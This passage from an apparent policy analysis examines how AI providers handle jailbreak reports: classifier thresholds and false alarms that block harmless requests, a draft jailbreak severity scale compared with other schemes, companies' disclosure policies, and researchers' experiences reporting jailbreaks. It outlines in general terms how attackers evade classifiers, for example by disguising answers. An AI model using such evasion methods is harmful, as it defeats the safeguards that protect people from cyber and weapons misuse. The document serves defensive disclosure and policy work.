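AISI's result is also incomplete, because the institute could not check whether OpenAI's final safeguards worked. OpenAI changed its safeguards several times after AISI's report, but it misconfigured the version it supplied for retesting. OpenAI says the final safeguards blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that its other outside testers had found, but that doesn't show whether they blocked AISI's.

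Automated search has made jailbreaks easier to find since January. CNAS describes how software can now refine an attack using only a model's visible responses. Providers can run similar searches before release, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6. But even if a provider blocks every good attack it finds, an attacker can succeed with one it missed.

A jailbreak can also succeed but make the model less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two older techniques on Claude Opus 4, its score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 per cent with one and 49 per cent with the other. Safeguards that force attackers to use such techniques therefore provide some protection even when they are bypassed. That protection may be shrinking, because the universal jailbreaks AISI found in GPT-5.6 appeared to leave the model's hacking abilities intact.

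### What false alarms cost

Anthropic's classifier in effect scores how dangerous each exchange looks and blocks those that score above a threshold. Anthropic sets its safety margin by choosing that threshold, and a lower threshold gives a larger margin. With a low threshold, the classifier also blocks requests that look only faintly suspicious, so a jailbreak that makes a dangerous request look somewhat safer may still fail. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch.

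The classifier added after Amazon's report sends more harmless coding requests to the older Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that within days of the model's return, some users complained of tighter limits on coding and blocked answers to basic biology questions.

Fable 5's safeguards were already intrusive before this change. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz estimated in June that they fired on about 5 per cent of a user's ordinary requests. That is one person's rough figure for cybersecurity, biology and advanced AI research combined, but it is a hundred times the 0.05 per cent of traffic that the January system flagged when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

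Even a small error rate on harmless requests matters, because so few requests are harmful. Suppose a provider receives ten million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its classifier blocks 90 per cent of the harmful requests and 0.5 per cent of the harmless ones. After a jailbreak report, the provider installs a stricter classifier that blocks 99 per cent of the harmful requests and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Each day, the new classifier blocks 90 more harmful requests and about 50,000 more harmless ones. These numbers are invented, but similar ones would give a similar result.

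| Requests blocked per day | Old classifier | Stricter classifier | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 990 | 90 |
| Harmless | 49,995 | 99,990 | 49,995 |

For each additional harmful request it blocks, the provider also blocks about 555 more harmless ones. The false-alarm rate rose by only half a percentage point, but harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to one. If every harmless request came from a different person, nearly 50,000 more people a day would have a request blocked unnecessarily. The number of attackers affected would probably be well below 90, since one attacker may send dozens of requests.

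Whether the stricter classifier is worthwhile depends on what the 90 requests would have achieved. Most of the 50,000 people lose little if an older model answers them instead, and one of the 90 requests might have led to an attack on a hospital. But if the attackers could get the same answers from another company's model, as Anthropic argued about Amazon's finding, the classifier inconveniences 50,000 people a day with almost no benefit.

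Mowshowitz makes a good point in the provider's favour. He thinks Anthropic would not have released Fable 5 without strong safeguards, so the practical alternative to a model that sends 5 per cent of requests to Opus is using Opus for everything. Anthropic similarly says it launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

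False alarms can also fall later. In Anthropic's tests, the biology classifier it retrained in August sent about 85 per cent fewer biology requests to a less capable model. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking, yet it reported fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch. Some of this improvement comes from better classifiers and some from Anthropic's decision to allow more.

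OpenAI faces the same trade-off. It says its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models, and acknowledges that they hinder some legitimate users. In biology, training made the model itself slightly more permissive. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly refused about 1 per cent of harmless requests, down from about 8 per cent for GPT-5.5. Its rate of safe responses to the most dangerous requests also fell, from 95.8 to 94.3 per cent, without the classifiers that check its answers.

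### Whether a few examples can block a whole class

Barton-Cooper and Gleave base their optimism about fixes on methods that need only a few examples of a jailbreak to block a whole class. *Rapid Response* (2024) provides some experimental support. In that study, software generated many similar examples from a handful of jailbreaks, and these were used to further train a guard model, which checks requests. The training substantially reduced the success of the jailbreaks the model was trained on and of some unfamiliar ones, but modestly increased refusals of harmless requests. The test used a fixed collection of attacks, so it doesn't show what happens once attackers adapt to the new defence.

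Anthropic has also blocked a class of jailbreaks by changing how its classifiers work. The method in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used one classifier for the question and another for the answer. Attackers learned to disguise answers so that a classifier without access to the question would not flag them. Cunningham and colleagues used a single classifier to check both together. This dealt with many possible disguises at once, and the rate of high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt fell by more than half. The exact size of the improvement is uncertain because they found only two such vulnerabilities in the new design.

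Google doubts that jailbreaks can be fully fixed. That doubt applies to the classes nobody has found yet, and AISI's repeated success against GPT-5.6 supports it. A few examples of a jailbreak are useful only after someone has found and reported them. This makes reporting jailbreaks quickly more valuable and weakens Google's argument that they are too numerous to be worth rewarding.

Katie Moussouris wrote on the Luta Security website that the behaviour in Amazon's report "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without weakening the model for defenders. More examples would not help a classifier much here, since an attacker and a defender may type the same words.

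Later events partly support her. Anthropic did block the technique, but the block also caused false alarms for ordinary programmers. In September it allowed every user to have Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code. It still blocks exploit development and searching compiled programs for flaws, a method that people without the source code more often use for attacks. The change allowed much of what Amazon's researchers had needed a workaround to get, so the best fix for a jailbreak of this kind may be to stop forbidding the request.

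When a provider can't tell from a request's wording whether it comes from an attacker or a defender, it can check who is asking. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives verified security workers help that the public version refuses, and Anthropic has a similar verification programme. Both companies can then keep stricter rules for everyone else while hindering defenders less. But a criminal who takes over a verified account also gets the more permissive version. OpenAI requires individual members to turn on extra account security to use its most capable cyber models.

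### Models that nobody can recall

Providers can make these repairs only to models they run themselves. A company that has published a model's weights can release a safer version, but people can keep using and sharing the old one. Moussouris warned in June that many foreign and open-weight systems would match Fable and Mythos "within months", and that American export controls could not reach them.

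An embargo is less useful for an open model, because there may be no fix to wait for. Some users reach the model through a company that hosts it, and that company can add a classifier or ban accounts. The developer can also use the report when it trains the next version. Neither measure protects anyone from a person who runs the old copy on their own computer, so defenders would gain more from a warning about the attacks the model makes easier.

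A developer has its best chance to limit misuse before it publishes the model's weights, when it can still leave material about weapons or cyberattacks out of the training data. Anyone with the weights could try to train the missing material back in, though this takes more skill and money than copying a jailbreak prompt.

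## How severe a jailbreak is, and who should grade it

Blocking tens of thousands of harmless requests a day may be justified to stop some jailbreaks but not others, depending on how much harm they could do. Someone therefore has to judge that harm before deciding how fast to fix a jailbreak, whom to warn and whether to restrict the model. When Amazon reported its finding in June 2026, the parties had no agreed way to do this. Anthropic complained afterwards that developers had no common standard for which findings to deal with first, and that governments had none for when to act.

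### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity draft

In early July Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, or CJS, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Project Glasswing partners. Like CVSS, CJS turns the answers to a few questions into one grade, but it measures what an attacker gains and how soon the jailbreak could cause real harm, rather than damage to the flawed system. It has four axes.

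| Axis | What the grader asks | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Widely available tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth of capability gain | On how many targets, tasks or types of attack does it work? | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many different targets or tasks |
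| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill does it take to get from the technique to a working attack? | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works with one prompt, on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

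Capability gain has a top score of 4. The existing tools in the comparison include vulnerability scanners, public collections of attack code, and fuzzers, which feed random input to a program to see whether it breaks. Anthropic lowers the score if the model's output is so poor that the attacker still has to supply expertise. For example, a jailbroken model might list twenty supposed flaws, and only an expert could tell which two are real.

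Capability gain depends on whether the output would help a professional hacker or only a beginner, while ease of weaponization depends on whether the attacker has to be good at prompting language models. A jailbreak that takes a prompting specialist all day but produces an attack few experts could write would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

The grader adds the four scores, and the total determines the level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes two of the company's examples. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks gets CJS-4. A jailbreak that produces a harmless demonstration of a common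 database attack, of the kind found in tutorials, gets CJS-0.

If capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise the calculated level is a minimum, which the grader may raise but not lower. Anthropic says the grader might raise it if the jailbreak has revealed a new and critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. Other possible reasons are that there is no quick fix, or that the jailbreak could become much more dangerous when combined with another unresolved one.

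Letting graders raise a grade makes up for a weakness in adding the scores. A jailbreak that is public, simple and broad but helps attackers only slightly could get a higher total than one that gives expert help with a single very damaging attack but is known only to its finder. Most people would worry more about the second jailbreak, and the grader can raise its grade.

The ban on lowering a grade gives less protection than it appears to, because a provider that wants a low grade could score capability gain at zero instead of reducing the total. It is also unclear whether a grader can raise a finding's grade once the scoring has stopped at zero.

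None of the axes covers whether criminals are already using the jailbreak. This is surprising, because Anthropic gave active use against power grids or banks as its example of the most severe kind, which would trigger immediate countermeasures. A grader could presumably raise the level for active use, but the calculation should include it.

Anthropic's emphasis on experts is also open to question. It makes sense if the main fear is a skilled team attacking a power grid. But ransomware businesses can use people of modest skill, and a jailbreak that turned thousands of beginners into competent attackers might do more damage than one that saved a few experts a week's work. Such a jailbreak would get extra points for breadth and ease, which partly solves the problem.

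### The same flaw in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a free logging component that many Java programs use. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let an attacker take over a server by getting it to log a specially written line of text.

Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding this flaw at two different times. It assumes that in December 2021 no other tool or model could have found it. The jailbreak would have given an attacker a way into servers around the world whose owners did not know they were vulnerable, so the capability gain is large and the finding is severe. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the attacker learns only what every scanner already detects. The capability gain is zero, so the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

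A CJS grade is therefore valid only for the date it was given, and it should list the tools the grader used for comparison. The grade can fall when another company releases a model that does the same job without a jailbreak, and it can rise when a confidential technique leaks. A provider that graded a jailbreak as medium in March would need to review the grade in June.

Graders also have to agree on what counts as an existing tool. One technique might jailbreak both Claude and ChatGPT. If each company then counts the other's jailbroken model as an existing tool, both can score capability gain at zero, even though the technique gives attackers something they could not get from either model before. Graders can avoid this by comparing a jailbroken model only with what other models do without a jailbreak.

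But some models are so cheap to jailbreak that attackers can treat them as ordinary tools. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost under $300 to jailbreak, and Grok cost $24 in its weakest area. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. A realistic grader would treat whatever an attacker can get from Grok for $24 as already available. But this would let one company's weak safeguards lower the grades of jailbreaks at all the others.

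### Scoring the Amazon finding

The two scorings below apply the draft to Amazon's finding about Fable 5. They are illustrations, not grades that Anthropic, Amazon or the government has issued. The left-hand scoring assumes Anthropic is right that other models could do everything Fable 5 did. The right-hand scoring assumes that the same technique, tried on harder code, would have made Fable 5 find flaws that no other public model could.

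| Axis | On Anthropic's account | If attackers gained something new |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | Above 0, and up to 4 if it greatly helped experts |
| Breadth | Not scored | Middling: it worked on several flaws, but only for finding and testing them |
| Ease of weaponization | Not scored | Middling: the request was simple, but the later steps were manual |
| Discoverability | Not scored | Debatable at first, then the full score once public |
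| Level | CJS-0 | Above CJS-0, probably the middle of the scale or higher |

A grader who accepts Anthropic's account stops at the first row, because Anthropic concluded from its retests that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities".

Under the other assumption, all four axes count. Anthropic treats as "high-risk" the ability to find flaws that other widely available models cannot find, and intends Fable 5's classifiers to block it. A jailbreak that reliably unlocked this ability would deserve a substantial score for capability gain. Its score for breadth would be above zero because Amazon's researchers used the technique on more than one flaw, although nobody has suggested that it unlocked ransomware or other malware.

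Discoverability is the hardest axis to score, because the draft supports opposite scores. Amazon was a trusted reporter and kept the method confidential, which gives a score of zero. But the method was little more than a rewording of an everyday request, so it might qualify for the full score as a technique that is practically public already. The question became easier after Katie Moussouris published a description, which Willison quoted on his blog, because anyone could then try the method.

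The parties could have argued about these three axes without resolving their disagreement. The researchers' steps are the same in both columns, and only the capability gain changes the result. David Sacks had described the jailbreak as a way past the safeguards that separated Fable 5 from Mythos. The capability gain was the whole difference between the two models if he was right, and zero if Anthropic was right.

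Anthropic's retests covered only the simple flaws in Amazon's report, so they support a score of zero for those outputs but not necessarily for the technique. Trying the technique on harder code, with other models for comparison, could have settled whether it also deserves a zero. Anthropic defines capability gain by what the jailbreak unblocks, but in the Log4Shell case it grades a single output. The draft should specify whether graders should score the output or the technique.

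### How other scales compare

Ben Hayum's plan at CNAS, published a few days before the CJS draft, also has four axes, though government agencies would apply them. Universality is whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, for many in one field or for many across several fields. Depth is whether it works in a single exchange, over a longer conversation or throughout a long task the model performs as an agent. Unlocks is how dangerous the resulting content is, from material already available to severe harms that would otherwise be out of reach. Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak.

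| What the grader wants to know | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How much it adds to an attacker's abilities | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request it works on | Breadth, within cybersecurity | Universality, across all fields |
| Whether it lasts through a long task | No separate axis | Depth |
| How much skill it takes to use | Ease of weaponization | Partly diffusion |
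| How easily people can obtain it | Discoverability | Diffusion |

Depth is a useful addition because a jailbreak that gets one forbidden answer may be much less dangerous than one that keeps an agent working for hours on breaking into a network. Anthropic's draft covers depth only indirectly. Hayum also distinguishes a technique described in public from a prompt posted in full, which matters to a researcher deciding how much to publish.

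However, Hayum gives no scores and no way to combine the four axes, so two officials could agree on every axis and still disagree about the overall grade. His scale also has no equivalent of Anthropic's zero rule, so an official might rate a universal jailbreak as serious because it was widespread, even if it unlocked only what a search engine would provide.

CNAS quotes early descriptions of the Amazon finding from Anthropic and the administration, and neither is close to a full assessment of its severity. Anthropic called it "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", which covers only universality. The administration stressed that a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported it, which is a reason to believe the report but not evidence of how severe the jailbreak was.

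Software companies had started grading AI flaws well before this. Microsoft (2023) added AI categories to its "bug bar", the guide its engineers use to rate reported flaws, so that outside researchers and its own staff could discuss reports in the same terms. Under the current version, Microsoft rates a prompt injection as critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or act on that user's behalf, without the victim doing anything. If the victim has to click on something, the rating drops to important. For attacks that extract information from a model, the rating depends mainly on how confidential the information is. Microsoft rates stealing a highly confidential model as critical and working out whether a particular public record was in the training data as low.

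Jailbreaks mostly fall outside these ratings. Microsoft lists harmful content separately and decides only whether a report is in scope for investigation, "without severity ratings". For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it wants reports of information that is not readily available to the public. Another category covers output that greatly reduces the effort, expertise or resources someone needs to do harm. Microsoft assesses almost the same thing as Anthropic does under capability gain, but gives only a yes or no.

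As a result, Microsoft can rate a leak of one customer's email as critical but has no grade for a jailbreak that explains an unpublished step in making a nerve agent. This makes some sense, because customers use security ratings to decide how urgently to install an update, and they have nothing to install for a jailbreak. But it also means Microsoft's ratings could not have helped in June. Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, similarly rates flaws that expose users' data or disrupt a model, but classes the production of harmful content as "AI safety" rather than as a security vulnerability.

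The bug bounty business 0DIN grades jailbreaks from 0 to 10. In its *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the score depends on how many vendors and models a technique affects, how many subjects it works on and how dangerous the output is. For some subjects, a jailbreak qualifies for the bounty only if it produces an answer that scores at least 70 per cent on a check for particular technical content. The check makes grading fast and consistent, but a model could pass by repeating textbook material, so a high score is weak evidence of capability gain.

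0DIN's score takes into account how many models a jailbreak works on, and Anthropic's does not. The CJS draft measures breadth by the number of tasks, so a technique that works on eight companies' models gets no more points than one that works only on Claude. That may not matter to a single provider deciding how fast to act, but a coordinator deciding whom to warn needs to know how many models are vulnerable.

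### Harms that a cyber scale leaves out

CJS covers only cyberattacks, which leaves out some online crime. Anthropic excludes scams and general financial crime from the scope of its cyber classifiers, although separate classifiers block some other cyber-related misuse. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS draft but want providers to develop similar scales for other catastrophic risks.

Biology is probably the easiest field to add. Anthropic already uses two thresholds in its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to make a new weapon. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached only the lower threshold. A grader could use the same thresholds to score what a jailbreak unlocks.

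The zero rule would need more care in biology. A low grade for an old software flaw does little harm because many owners have patched it, but a method for making a pathogen is just as dangerous ten years after publication. A model may also help a beginner a great deal by connecting scattered papers and correcting mistakes, even if every fact it uses is public. A biology scale should therefore compare what a person could achieve using the jailbroken model with what they could achieve using a library, not only check whether the information is public.

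Capability gain is the wrong measure of severity for self-harm. If a user gets past a chatbot's safeguards and it encourages him to hurt himself, he may learn nothing he couldn't have found elsewhere. The draft's method would score the jailbreak zero and assess it no further, though the result could be fatal. A suitable scale would have to account for how vulnerable the user was and how strongly the model encouraged him.

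False output has a similar problem. Anyone can write a lie about an election without a model, so the harm depends less on new abilities than on how many people see and believe it. A wrong drug dose given to a patient who asked in good faith involves no attacker. Microsoft lists self-harm and deliberately false content among the problems it may investigate, but has no severity ratings for these either. One scale for every bad answer would probably be too vague to help anyone, but separate scales would make it harder for a company to compare serious cases across fields.

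### Who should do the grading

Access to its own safeguards and logs helps a provider grade a jailbreak quickly, but the provider also has an interest in grading it low. Companies like to advertise that their models withstood outside testers, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that admitting to a successful universal jailbreak damages a provider's reputation. They add that a finding one developer puts in its top category "might barely raise an eyebrow" at another.

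Providers already decide such cases alone. In its biological bounty, Anthropic considers only jailbreaks that reveal substantial harmful information, "based on our sole criteria and discretion". SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the company also rejected Pliny's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic may have been right both times it rejected a claim about Fable 5, but it was judging its own product, and people who doubted its answer had no one else to ask.

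Other possible graders have conflicts of interest too. People who find jailbreaks want high grades because they bring money and attention. Officials may want to justify an order they have already given. Amazon, Microsoft and Google know enough to grade a jailbreak of Claude, but all three sell their own AI services, and Amazon is also a large investor in Anthropic.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in a newsletter for security professionals, argues that a framework owned by the companies whose models it grades will meet the same distrust as a vulnerability score run by software vendors. It recommends handing the work to an industry body, preferably OWASP, which is developing its own AI Vulnerability Scoring System. That system had reached version 0.8 and covers many kinds of AI flaw, with an initial focus on agents. The project's founding members include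 people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NIST and the NSA, as well as the article's author, who acknowledges the bias.

Resilient Cyber also warns against relying on any single score, after long experience with CVSS. It cites research that found fixing flaws by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing them at random. CISA has since told federal agencies to set repair deadlines using a decision method called SSVC instead of CVSS. A CVSS base score leaves out whether anyone is exploiting a flaw and whether attackers can reach the affected machine, and a CJS grade would have similar gaps. Deployers would still have to make their own assessment, because a jailbreak that is a nuisance in a shop's chatbot is an emergency in an agent that can change a company's live systems.

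Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a published rubric and an appeal to an independent expert. They suggest basing the rubric on existing standards where there are any, such as BioTIER for biology. The CJS draft provides much of what such a rubric would need for cyberattacks. It also weakens the case for keeping the biological rubrics entirely secret, since a company can publish its criteria without publishing its test questions.

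An appeal would be most valuable on capability gain, because it can decide the whole grade and the provider has the strongest reason to score it low. The provider's private knowledge also helps less here than one might expect. To compare a jailbroken model with other tools, a grader needs the technique, accounts with several companies and someone who understands the subject. Government testers and a few independent organisations have all three. The provider's logs are more useful for finding out whether the technique has spread. It would be sensible for the provider to reproduce the jailbreak and supply evidence of any spread, and for an outsider to score capability gain whenever the finder or a government disputes the provider's score.

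Agreeing on a grade would not settle what to do about the jailbreak. Anthropic has promised a fast response to the most severe class, but the draft does not link any level to government action. Officials and a provider could agree that a jailbreak is CJS-3 and still disagree about whether to withdraw the model.

In late November 2026 Anthropic was still calling the scale an "early draft". No government or other provider appears to have adopted it publicly, not even the companies that were helping to write it. Anthropic seems to use it, since in September it reported no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1 in its system card and linked to the draft. If "critical" there means CJS-4, the statement does not rule out jailbreaks at CJS-3, which Anthropic calls high.

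## Whether reports reach someone who acts on them

Supporters of provider control assume that a report sent to the company will reach an engineer who can fix the problem. The public record partly supports this assumption. A few companies have fixed reported flaws within days or weeks, but most AI companies do not invite jailbreak reports, and several independent researchers say they received no reply to theirs.

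### What 264 companies agree to receive

Piao and colleagues, at the University of Edinburgh, studied which reports AI companies say they will accept. They drew their sample from product lists in nine AI categories published by Gartner, a market research firm whose lists businesses use when buying software. Merging the entries for companies with several products left 264 companies. The sample includes companies that develop models, make applications such as coding assistants, or sell tools for building AI systems, but not those that only put a chatbot on their website.

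For each company, Piao and colleagues searched the main bug bounty platforms, the web and the company's own site. They also looked for a security.txt file, a standard file in which a website gives its security contact. They found no reporting channel for 96 companies, or 36 per cent. Another 21 gave only a contact address. About 16 per cent ran an unpaid disclosure programme, and 40 per cent offered a bounty. The search may have missed some channels, but a researcher with a jailbreak to report would probably have had the same trouble finding them.

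Only 48 companies, or 18 per cent, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. But about half of the companies that develop models did, and only 8 per cent of those developers had no reporting channel. The figures for developers are more relevant to jailbreaks than the overall ones, because the company that develops a model is usually the one that has to fix it.

Piao and colleagues then counted which kinds of AI flaw the companies explicitly accepted or excluded. The table gives some of their results.

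| Type of flaw | Companies accepting reports | Companies excluding them |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model or its secrets through queries) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false output) | 1 | 6 |

Companies are most willing to hear about attacks that expose their customers' data or their own intellectual property, and least willing to hear about the content a model produces. But only 11 of the 264 companies took any position on jailbreaks, so the table doesn't show how the other 253 would treat a report. An exclusion also doesn't always mean that a company refuses reports. OpenAI and Anthropic both exclude ordinary jailbreaks from their main bounties but accept them by another route.

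Eight of the companies excluded AI flaws of all kinds on the grounds that they had no demonstrable impact on security, and seven said the model was behaving as expected. Five objected that such problems could not be reproduced reliably, and two that they could not be patched. As with Google's objections, a company could decline to pay for a report for most of these reasons and still read it.

Piao and colleagues sorted the companies into three profiles:

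- **Proactive (46 companies).** They explain which AI reports they want. Nine give detailed guidance, 29 simply add AI products or flaws to an existing list, and eight, including OpenAI, send people to a separate form or address that pays nothing.
- **Silent (115 companies).** Their policies do not mention AI flaws. For 49 of them, the bounty platform that hosts the policy lets a reporter choose an AI category anyway.
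- **Restrictive (103 companies).** These are the 96 with no channel and seven that refuse AI reports outright.

Whether a company is rated supportive or silent is a poor guide to what it does with a jailbreak. Google, Meta and Anthropic are among the nine most supportive companies, yet all three exclude jailbreaks from their main programmes. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, counts as silent but has fixed a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run code. Piao and colleagues measured what companies publish, so they could not see private programmes or what happens to a report after it arrives.

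Their policy data also end in August 2025, so they leave out the AI reward programme that Google opened that October, OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty of March 2026 and the cyber programme that Anthropic opened after the Fable 5 shutdown. Of these, only Anthropic's invites anyone to report ordinary jailbreaks, and it covers only jailbreaks of one model for cyberattacks. The later changes have helped some researchers, but the overall pattern has not reversed.

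### How the policies compare with incidents and research

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 real incidents involving companies in their sample and with 260 academic papers. Those totals are from the abstract; the totals in the body of the paper are 319 incidents and 359 papers. The incidents came from the AI Incident Database and ran to the end of 2024, and the papers came from four leading security conferences.

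Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 per cent of the incidents, but only about 5 per cent of the companies accepted reports about such content. Companies and academics paid more attention to technical attacks. Model theft and adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model err, featured heavily in several large companies' policies but accounted for less than 10 per cent of incidents.

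Companies were also slower than researchers to respond to some attacks. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, and Google and Microsoft became the first companies to say they would accept reports of such attacks in 2023. The delay was much shorter for jailbreaks and prompt injection, which became widely known only after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

Piao and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison has limits. The incident database depends on journalists and the public, so it contains more embarrassing chatbot answers than break-ins that a company quietly repaired. Security conferences favour technical papers. It is still reasonable to conclude that companies are least likely to invite reports of the failures that the public notices most. However, better jailbreak reporting would not have prevented all of these incidents, because a model can give a biased or false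 answer without anyone attacking it.

### What happened to individual reports

The most useful public record of individual reports is a log kept by Thomas Rivasseau, a researcher at McGill University. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) describes how he told three companies about the same kind of jailbreak in the spring of 2026, so their responses are easier to compare than most.

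He emailed Anthropic's user safety address in April and again on 20 May, and received no meaningful feedback. He then wrote to Anthropic employees whose addresses he had found on their research papers. One of them answered, accepted a detailed report and assured him it would go to the relevant teams.

OpenAI responded much better. Rivasseau submitted the company's content form on 20 May and received useful replies within days. He sent the support staff a full transcript and an explanation, and they passed his findings to the responsible teams. On the same day, he reported the problem to Google twice through Gemini's built-in reporting function, with details and screenshots, and received no reply.

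This is one person's account of one jailbreak. OpenAI replied, but the log does not include a confirmed fix from any of the three companies. Anthropic may have given the report low priority because it concerned Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, which were not its newest models. But the company could have told him so in a sentence, and he would not have needed to search research papers for someone to write to.

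In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the email included screenshots of several extremely harmful answers. One screenshot, partly blacked out, showed the model giving clear instructions for a chemical weapon. The company sent only an automated response. Someone at SpaceXAI may have read the email and acted on it without telling him, but he had no way to know, so he could not judge whether it was safe to publish.

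He and Gleave add that they have had to contact people they know at AI companies to draw attention to their findings. Rivasseau eventually did much the same with strangers. If a report reaches an engineer only when the reporter knows one or writes to several until one answers, a hobbyist who finds an equally serious jailbreak is much less likely to be heard.

A different complaint appeared in December 2026. According to *Anthropic* (2026), an article on the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr, a researcher who had worked with staff at the institute that runs CERT/CC told Anthropic about two jailbreaks that affected Claude. The company marked them "resolved", but shortly before its stock market listing he tried one again and found that exactly the same prompts still worked. He says his emails about it went unanswered.

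The article gives only his side. Anthropic may have blocked the jailbreak on its models at the time and then released a new one that was vulnerable to it. Or "resolved" may have meant only that someone had closed the ticket. Either way, the case shows why people who report jailbreaks need to know what the company changed and on which model. If they could also rerun the test after each release, they would catch a returning weakness with almost no work from the provider.

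Problems of this kind predate chatbots. Piao and colleagues recall that Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson told several companies about a text-encoding attack on their language systems but received little response, and that most of the model providers did not introduce a fix at the time.

### Cases where companies acted quickly

Other reports went much better. OpenAI fixed the two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day. Anthropic announced its new classifier 18 days after the export order over Amazon's finding. In August 2026 the security company Varonis published an attack on Microsoft's Copilot that could steal a user's data after a single click. Microsoft had given the flaw a CVE number and patched its own servers by the day of publication, and Varonis found no evidence that attackers had used it, according to *Policy Pulse*.

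CAISI and Amazon could reach senior people at the companies concerned. CAISI and Varonis had found conventional security flaws, which companies already have staff and procedures to handle. Barton-Cooper's email had neither advantage, but outsiders sometimes get results with ordinary jailbreaks too. OpenAI answered Rivasseau within days. It also mitigated the ChatGPT-4o jailbreak reported through CERT/CC and thanked the finder. The CERT/CC case modestly supports using a coordinator, because a company may take a report more seriously after CERT/CC's staff have reproduced it.

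Publicity can also bring a quick response. After Pliny claimed publicly that he had bypassed Fable 5, Anthropic examined his examples. According to Eduard Kovacs of SecurityWeek, it concluded that some of the outputs did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had got truly dangerous content past the safeguards.

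Anthropic's answer may well have been correct, and it was much more detailed than anything Rivasseau received by email. The comparison is a little unfair, because Pliny's claim concerned the company's newest model during a week of intense press coverage. But a researcher who watched both cases could reasonably decide that posting on social media works better than writing to the company. Providers that want confidential reports have to make reporting privately at least as rewarding as posting publicly.

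These cases don't show how often reports succeed. People a company ignores have a reason to complain in public, while those it thanks may have nothing to write about or may have signed a non-disclosure agreement. The companies could settle this by publishing how many jailbreak reports they receive, how long they take to reply and how many reports lead to a change. Google published some of these figures for the first year of its AI rewards programme, which excluded jailbreaks.

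### Scattered inboxes

Some reports go unanswered simply because they were sent to the wrong place. Anthropic is a good example because it has more channels for jailbreaks than most companies. A researcher who follows the usual convention and opens Anthropic's security.txt file finds a HackerOne form and a link to the company's disclosure policy. In that policy, Anthropic excludes adversarial testing of its models and asks people to send jailbreaks to its user safety address. In the bounty terms it published on 7 May 2026, Anthropic also excludes jailbreaks but gives a different address for them.

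Universal jailbreaks for biological threats have their own public reporting form and a private bounty. Since July, cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 have gone to a separate HackerOne programme, and Anthropic has another address for comments on its cyber safeguards. Rivasseau wrote that he could find no jailbreak channel other than the user safety address. Anthropic had published the second address 13 days before his last email, but in the terms of a bounty that did not cover his finding, so it is understandable that he missed it.

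Someone who picks the wrong channel may also lose the promises that come with the right one. Anthropic promises in its security vulnerability policies to acknowledge reports within three business days, but those policies exclude jailbreaks. The promise therefore does not clearly apply to an email about a jailbreak, and Rivasseau's experience suggests that it did not in practice. In Piao and colleagues' sample, 65 per cent of the policies that mentioned AI gave a specific response time, compared with 31 per cent of the policies that did not mention AI. A company may respond more promptly to the reports it wants than to those it redirects to another channel.

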